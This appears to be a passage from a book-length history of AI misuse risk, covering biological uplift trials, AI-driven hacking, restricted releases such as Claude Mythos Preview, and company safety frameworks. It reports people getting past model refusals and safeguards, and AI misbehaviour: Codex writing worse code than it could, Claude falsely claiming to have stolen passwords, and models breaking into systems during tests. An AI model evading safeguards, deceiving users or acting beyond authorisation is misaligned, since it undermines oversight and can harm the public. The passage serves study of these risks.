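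A lack of expertise may also have protected the public in the past. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, discussed the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis for the failure is that the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic point about the agent he was working with. Sandbrink found that ChatGPT could explain that point. He acknowledged that the cult also failed for other reasons.

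### What uplift measures

A chatbot can answer a dangerous question correctly without making anyone more dangerous, since the same answer may be in a library. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, the difference that the model makes:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with existing tools

If 40 out of 100 untrained people can produce a workable plan for a difficult experiment with a chatbot, and 38 out of 100 similar people can do it with a search engine, the chatbot's uplift is only 2 percentage points. If only 5 out of 100 can do it with a search engine, the uplift is 35 points. The chatbot group's results are the same in both cases, so testing that group alone would not reveal the difference.

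Many studies report uplift as a ratio, which can look dramatic when success is rare. A rise from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 4 is a fourfold increase, but an uplift of only 0.03 percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how much harm each success causes. Uplift on one step also differs from uplift on a whole attack, because someone with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory.

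### A drug company's thought experiment

The first widely noticed demonstration involved chemistry and did not use a language model. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to give a talk on how drug-discovery software might be misused. The company's researchers admitted that the thought "had never previously struck us".

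In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment with their drug-discovery software. The software designed molecules and scored them as possible medicines, penalizing any it predicted would be toxic. For a talk, they made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. They withheld details of the method when they published.

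Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not how toxic the resulting molecules were. In *A different shade of grey*, a response written soon after the exercise was published, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had plenty of chemical warfare agents. A would-be attacker can choose from known poisons, and still has to make and deliver one. The exercise provides little evidence about uplift because it did not measure whether the software helps with making or delivering a poison.

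The work got the attention of governments. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, lists the contacts that followed in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They included White House officials, the FBI and the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Ekins also asks in the slides whether the work should have been done at all.

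### GPT-4 and a class at MIT

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for similar dangers before releasing it in March 2023. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for many kinds of problems, and some of the experts tested whether the model could help people develop or obtain nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI described the results in a document called a system card.

Specialists who tested GPT-4 concluded that access to it was not enough to make a biological weapon, but that it could save time by finding obscure public information and explaining it to a non-expert. They put some of the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours. It also made factual errors, particularly in long answers, and some of its suggestions were vague or impractical. This early comparison of a model with existing tools was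 informal. It measured how quickly specialists could find information and did not test whether a novice could make a weapon.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) gave a more alarming account, based on a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to ask GPT-4 and several other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how scientists produce viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed to ways of obtaining materials and outside help.

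The chatbots answered most questions freely. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, while the third met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that the training meant to make chatbots refuse had failed. They also predicted that as soon as scientists credibly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, language models would make it widely accessible.

Soice and colleagues did not think any of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic, even if someone tried to start one. The chatbots had also overlooked an important obstacle to making one of the viruses. The researchers did no laboratory work, and they said that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

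The researchers acknowledged that the exercise was informal. They had not registered a plan in advance or kept detailed records, and the students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group used search engines alone, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added.

Soice and colleagues recommended that outside specialists test models before release and that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen every order. They also suggested removing the most dangerous publications from models' training data. By their preliminary estimate, these publications made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. Screening DNA orders works whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

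### Anthropic's warning

Over roughly the same months, Anthropic was testing its own models with biosecurity specialists, and its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports more than 150 hours of this work. The specialists used a version of the model without the monitoring tools that protected the public service, and learned how to get around the model's refusals. In most areas the model rarely gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, but in some it did so frequently, and larger models did better.

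Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It judged these effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic listed measuring how much a model helps compared with a search engine as future research, so the claim about the internet was based on the specialists' judgement rather than a controlled comparison.

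Some of the evidence for rapid growth came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that did red teaming for Anthropic. Its chair described the work in Casagrande (2023), *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, for a Senate forum that December. The consultants wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making a biological weapon and asked the models each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once.

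Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study in 2022 would have found little risk, and that by 2024 there might be models that could really help an attacker. The results were better evidence about the direction of progress than about uplift, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison with other sources of information.

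Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He had told Open Philanthropy eight years earlier that misuse was neglected, and he now described a specific threat. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps in causing biological harm required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could supply part of it, though unreliably. He called these abilities "the first, nascent signs of risk".

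He forecast that, unless developers put suitable safeguards in place, there would be a substantial risk within two to three years of AI systems supplying all the missing pieces. That would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He extrapolated from the progress of existing models and published no measurements from the biological tests.

Amodei divided AI risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term risks. The short-term risks included bias and misinformation. The long-term risks included systems that escape human control, which he considered real but too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly. He suggested approaching them by dealing with more imminent risks that would "serve as practice". He classed biological misuse as a medium-term risk, and he wanted tests for national security dangers to have top priority because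 those dangers were both imminent and severe.

Biology became the leading misuse concern partly because senators could worry about biological weapons without accepting a theory of superintelligence, and because governments already had specialists in those weapons. Both Democrats and Republicans expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). But Amodei was asking Congress to act on evidence he would share only privately, since Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish.

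### Chatbots and biological design tools

Anthropic and the MIT class had studied chatbots, while Urbina and colleagues had used specialised scientific software. Sandbrink argued that the two kinds of AI create different risks. A chatbot could make existing knowledge available to more people. A biological design tool, which learns from biological data and helps design proteins or other biological agents, could let experts make something more dangerous than was possible before. If the two were combined, more people might gain access to these new capabilities.

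He thought chatbots could teach novices, help them plan and eventually assist with experiments. Their effect would depend partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. A chatbot may not help much with the feel of handling a pipette. But experienced scientists also know many small adjustments they could describe if asked, and an AI assistant might learn to supply these.

Sandbrink thought design tools mattered more for skilled groups and governments. States have sometimes hesitated to use biological weapons because the effects are hard to predict and might harm their own side. Better design might reduce that hesitation. In 2023, these tools could produce only proteins with fairly simple functions, and Sandbrink called many of the risks he discussed still speculative.

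Safeguards for chatbots do not transfer easily to design tools. A company that sells access to a chatbot can monitor its customers, but academics and companies often published design tools openly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Almost as many of them appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

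### The comparison with the internet

Critics of the 2023 evidence asked how much of the information people could have found without a chatbot. Sandbrink, who was worried about biological misuse, pointed out that the MIT exercise had no comparison group searching for the same information on the internet. He considered it an open question whether the chatbots of the day taught dangerous subjects any better than search engines did.

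Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this objection into a general test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about models with open weights, which some people wanted to restrict because of biological risks. They argued that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from releasing such a model, compared with technology that people already have. A study needs to cover six points to establish it:

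| Point to establish | What this might involve in biology |
|---|---|
| The threat | Whether the attacker is a novice looking for instructions or a trained scientist |
| The existing risk | What that person could do with search engines, textbooks and published papers |
| The existing defences | Whether DNA suppliers and health agencies would catch or contain an attempt |
| Evidence of marginal risk | A comparison of people who have the model with people who do not |
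| Ease of defending against the new risk | Whether those suppliers and agencies could adapt |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How far the conclusion depends on guesses, for instance about future models |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to published work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They did not claim to have shown that the risk was small.

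Their test is suitable for deciding whether to release one more model. It is less suitable for judging a long series of releases, because each release raises the baseline, as happened during the staged release of GPT-2. Comparing every model with the tools of 2022 would avoid this problem.

### The first controlled studies

Two organisations published controlled comparisons within about a week of each other in January 2024. RAND (2024), an American research institute, had asked teams of researchers to play terrorists or other hostile groups and plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans.

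RAND concluded that the models available in the summer of 2023 "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. AI CERTs, a company that certifies people in AI skills, reports that plans made with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans made without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Casagrande, whose firm collaborated on the study, had earlier described a preliminary finding that teams with a model were better at planning the operational side of an attack, but not the scientific side.

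Few teams took part, so RAND could have missed a modest effect. The teams also used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a larger but shorter study, concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The participants then answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

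GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain might mean that people with training ask better questions and notice more mistakes, but the study was too small to establish this.

OpenAI found a small difference and could not tell whether it was real. A forum post overstated this conclusion in its title, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, found the results worrying and argued that OpenAI had set too strict a standard for significance.

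These two studies supported the critics' view of the 2023 models. They weakened the suggestion that existing chatbots gave an attacker much that the internet did not, but they did not contradict Amodei's forecast, which concerned later models.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

By 2025, company tests were showing more uplift. That March, Anthropic reported that its newest model had given novices some uplift in planning tasks related to biological weapons. Even the best plan made with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

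Two months later, Anthropic ran a similar test of Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that such company trials had only about eight to ten participants.

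On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company used programs to check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these safeguards under its published rules. It had ruled this out for earlier models, but said it could not do so for Opus 4 and was acting as a precaution.

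OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. By then, both companies had changed how they released a product because of biological risk, less than two years after OpenAI had found "at most a mild uplift". The decisions show how seriously the companies took the risk, but they are weak evidence of its size because both acted before they were sure.

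### From the screen to the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues, mainly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested uplift by giving 57 biology novices difficult questions and design tasks to complete on a computer. The tasks came from eight sets of tests, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

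The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices did not use the models as well as they could have. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

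These tests measure knowledge and planning, but an attacker also has to do physical work. In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees who had never worked in a laboratory attempted a standard exercise with bacteria. Some could use an AI model, while the control group had only the internet. About ten people took part, too few to give a clear answer.

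*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked on five tasks that represent skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, which ran the trial, randomly chose 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models did not have the usual filters for dangerous biology.

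The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The measured uplift was about minus 1.4 percentage points, although a difference of one person means little.

Other results favoured the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the others. The group with models also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining the results for all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have raised the chance of success considerably or even lowered it.

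Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the central tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

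One interpretation was that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by practice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey had already argued against relying on this barrier, citing a Norwegian extremist who had carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. Jia, Bostock and Mak likewise argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

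Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined a task that begins with choosing the right materials on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well as the right ones, and later used the wrong ones.

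Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the 12 successes were 41% of those who had a chance, not 21%. Bad advice from the models had caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and gave better answers to poorly worded questions. They expected a new trial to find more uplift, but they had tested the new models on old problems, not with new participants.

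### The forecast in 2026

The two to three years covered by Amodei's prediction ended in July 2026. His prediction that models would acquire much of the specialist knowledge has held up well. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical questions about laboratory problems. The mistakes that misled novices that summer have also become less common.

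His larger claim, that without safeguards many more people would become technically able to carry out an attack, remains unproven. No large trial has shown that untrained people complete the necessary laboratory work much more often with a model's help, and the only trial large enough to be informative used models from the start of his forecast period. The absence of a known attack doesn't settle the question, because his forecast was about what could happen without safeguards, and the leading companies installed them.

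The evidence of uplift for trained people has grown stronger. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on average when planning a catastrophic scenario with AI, compared with 0.37 using only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Sandbrink's two kinds of AI have also begun to merge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language models that can do some biological design work themselves, and RAND has begun testing how well such systems choose and use specialised biological tools.

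Some of the most worrying users Anthropic has reported were scientists, too. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five cases from September 2026 in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told her that nobody could tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme, since the same research can serve medicine or defence. In one case, a group linked to a military research institute took its request to a model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

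## Cyberattack as a measured risk

Active Site needed eight weeks and 153 people to test whether chatbots help beginners in a biology laboratory. Hacking is easier to test because it takes place on computers, and a program can often check whether an attempt has worked. Hacking had been on the misuse agenda since 2018, and in 2021 OpenAI began measuring how useful its models were to hackers.

### Codex and GPT-4

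The first model OpenAI examined this way was Codex, a version of GPT fine-tuned on public code to write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, includes a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering for working out how a system could cause harm. The analysis covers misalignment and security under separate headings, alongside over-reliance, bias, jobs, the environment and the law.

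OpenAI's researchers described a model as misaligned when it could do what the user wanted but did something else. Codex, for example, tended to write worse code than it could when a programmer's existing code contained subtle mistakes, because it had learned to produce text that resembled its training data. Instructing it to write correct code did not solve the problem, and the gap between the code it wrote and the code it could write was wider in larger models.

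The security heading covers criminals who use the model on purpose. The researchers concluded from their tests that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", though they expected stronger models to need further study. They recommended monitoring customers and limiting their rate of use, and warned that such measures might not keep pace with better models. They also noted that Codex could write insecure code for an honest programmer, which a criminal might later exploit, a hazard that falls under both headings.

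Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues described the method in more detail in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They wanted to know how complex a specification a model could understand and carry out compared with a human programmer, since the hazards depend on this ability. The first author, Heidy Khlaaf, later became a prominent critic of how AI companies describe such risks.

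OpenAI hired outside security specialists to test GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. They found that the model could draft convincing phishing messages when given background on the target, but was poor at identifying targets. It could explain some flaws in short pieces of code, but did badly at building attacks that used them. OpenAI judged in the system card that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at most of the work of breaking into a network, so the help it added for attackers was small and mostly in writing.

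### A contest for defenders

In August 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided support. A similar DARPA contest in 2016 used programs written for the event. This time the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software that many companies rely on.

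In the August 2025 final, the competing systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. This is the more persuasive result, since a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that has survived years of use.

### How researchers measure hacking ability

Most tests of a model's hacking ability take one of four forms.

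| Test | What the model has to do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Covers one skill at a time |
| Known flaws | Trigger or exploit a flaw that developers have already repaired | The model may have seen the answer in training |
| Simulated network | Carry out a whole attack on an imitation of an organisation's computers | Often has no defenders |
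| Unknown flaws | Search current software for flaws that nobody has reported | Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed |

Britain's AI Security Institute reported results from the first and third kinds in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute began in 2023 by questioning chatbots and has since had to make its tests much harder. No model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

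The institute's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model averaged 16. But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended targets.

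Tests like these are cheap enough to repeat with every new model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD that together cost under $20,000. But the tests do not measure uplift directly, because they usually involve a model working alone, with no comparison group of people using older tools. The missing comparison matters less as models become able to do the whole job, since a beginner then only has to ask. The paper also reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a serious attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Those engineers were hardly typical beginners, but the laboratory trials produced nothing comparable.

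Defenders also benefit from a model that can find software flaws, which is much less true of a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A software company can search its own product for flaws before an attacker does, and one repair protects everybody who installs it. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. The team expected the same to happen eventually with language models, after a dangerous period.

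The damage from a cyberattack is also usually easier to undo than that from an infectious disease, which nobody can recall. A company can restore its files from a backup. But patients may die while a hospital's computers are down, and stolen medical records can't be made private again.

### The hacking forecasts of 2018

Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to speed up the search for software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them, help attackers choose targets, and reduce the skilled labour each attack needs. By February 2023, when their five-year period ended, there was little public sign of this. Ilia Kolochenko had predicted no substantial new digital risk within five years, and he was right about that period.

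The evidence was still thin a year later. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models to look things up, translate documents, draft text and fix coding errors, and OpenAI considered the benefit limited.

The change came in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole data, threatened to publish it, and used Claude to help decide what to take and how much money to demand. In November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that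 people had stepped in for only a few decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic also said that Claude had sometimes hindered the spies by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others check it. In at least one further case, according to cybersecurity researchers cited in an article on the AI Now Institute's website, someone used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government.

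One criminal with an AI agent was doing work that would once have taken a team, as the 2018 group had predicted, though their date was off by about two and a half years.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Mythos Preview, generally available. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised them up to $100 million of free use to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

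Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues thought its hacking ability had come from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a company could not easily build a model with those improvements but without that ability.

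Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave its ability to build attacks as a primary reason for the restriction. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for the previous model.

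OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 on the basis of a forecast. Anthropic had direct evidence but could show very little of it, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, so when Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had that exact document in April.

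### Was it marketing?

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, said that caution might be justified but that the announcement was partly a publicity stunt. Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained on X that Anthropic had omitted the facts needed to judge its claim: how many of the reported flaws were false alarms, how the model compared with existing security tools, and how much checking people had done by hand.

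Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic had screened those reports first, so the figure does not measure how often the model was wrong before screening.

Some later evidence supported the sceptics. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

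Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brings this evidence together and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Some people considered GPT-5.5 just as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch explained that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was similar to GPT-5.5.

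The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch noted that Anthropic's free credits had paid for a lot of extra searching, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

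The developer Simon Willison reached a similar view on the day of the announcement, in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The AI Security Institute's evaluation is the best reply to the charge of marketing, though, because it came from a government body with nothing to sell. Anthropic clearly benefited from the publicity and also gave up sales to the general public, but neither fact settles how dangerous the model was.

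### Public versions with safeguards

Anthropic aimed to eventually sell models this strong with safeguards. In June it released Mythos 5 and a public version, Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 refuses requests related to cybersecurity or passes them to a weaker model.

Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records the order as an export control directive of 12 June. Fortune (2026) quoted a blog post in which Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. But officials had said they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June.

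OpenAI faced the same decision that autumn. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model to the public on 3 September but at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

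OpenAI planned for two dangers: malicious people using Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The Codex paper had made the same distinction five years earlier, but by the time of Astra the second danger was no longer hypothetical, because models had broken into real systems during tests. To counter malicious use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests. It refused 91.5% of them in tests using prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also used separate programs to monitor conversations.

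Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Anthropic had restricted access in April, but in October it opened three levels of access to qualified security professionals.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

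In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. On 21 October the PHP project, whose programming language runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, either of which could let an attacker run programs on a web server. OpenAI said that the security firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026).

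*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI presented the episode as a success for defence because AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That order of events is less certain, because Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker could have found the flaws independently or heard about them from a leak.

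A repair also protects only those who install it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took some supporting services offline until it could update them safely. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers had to fix seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October repair was incomplete. AI had sped up finding flaws more than it had sped up repairing them properly.

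### The dispute over cryptography

Software flaws can be repaired one program at a time, but encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. If one turns out to be easier than expected, every system that depends on it has to change. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because the world was already moving to "post-quantum" encryption, designed to resist future quantum computers, and AI could test the new methods before everyone relied on them.

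Other findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused.

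On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, publicly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both planned to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

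The NSA then disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026). The two companies' statement did not name the affected algorithms, so outside cryptographers could not judge how serious the weaknesses were.

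## The company frameworks of 2023

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in 2026 under rules it had first published in December 2023. Anthropic had published similar rules three months before that. Both are frontier frameworks, which require a company to strengthen its safeguards when its most advanced models reach set levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Before these frameworks, the risk of misuse had mainly affected how a company released a finished model and who could use it. Under the frameworks, it could also be a reason to stop training a model.

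### Capability and propensity

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out much of the reasoning behind the company frameworks. Toby Shevlane had moved to Google DeepMind, and his 20 co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Co-authors Jack Clark, Shahar Avin and Allan Dafoe had also helped write the 2018 report on malicious use.

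The group was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It wanted developers to test whether a model can cause such harm and whether it has a propensity to do so. Tests of propensity are called alignment evaluations.

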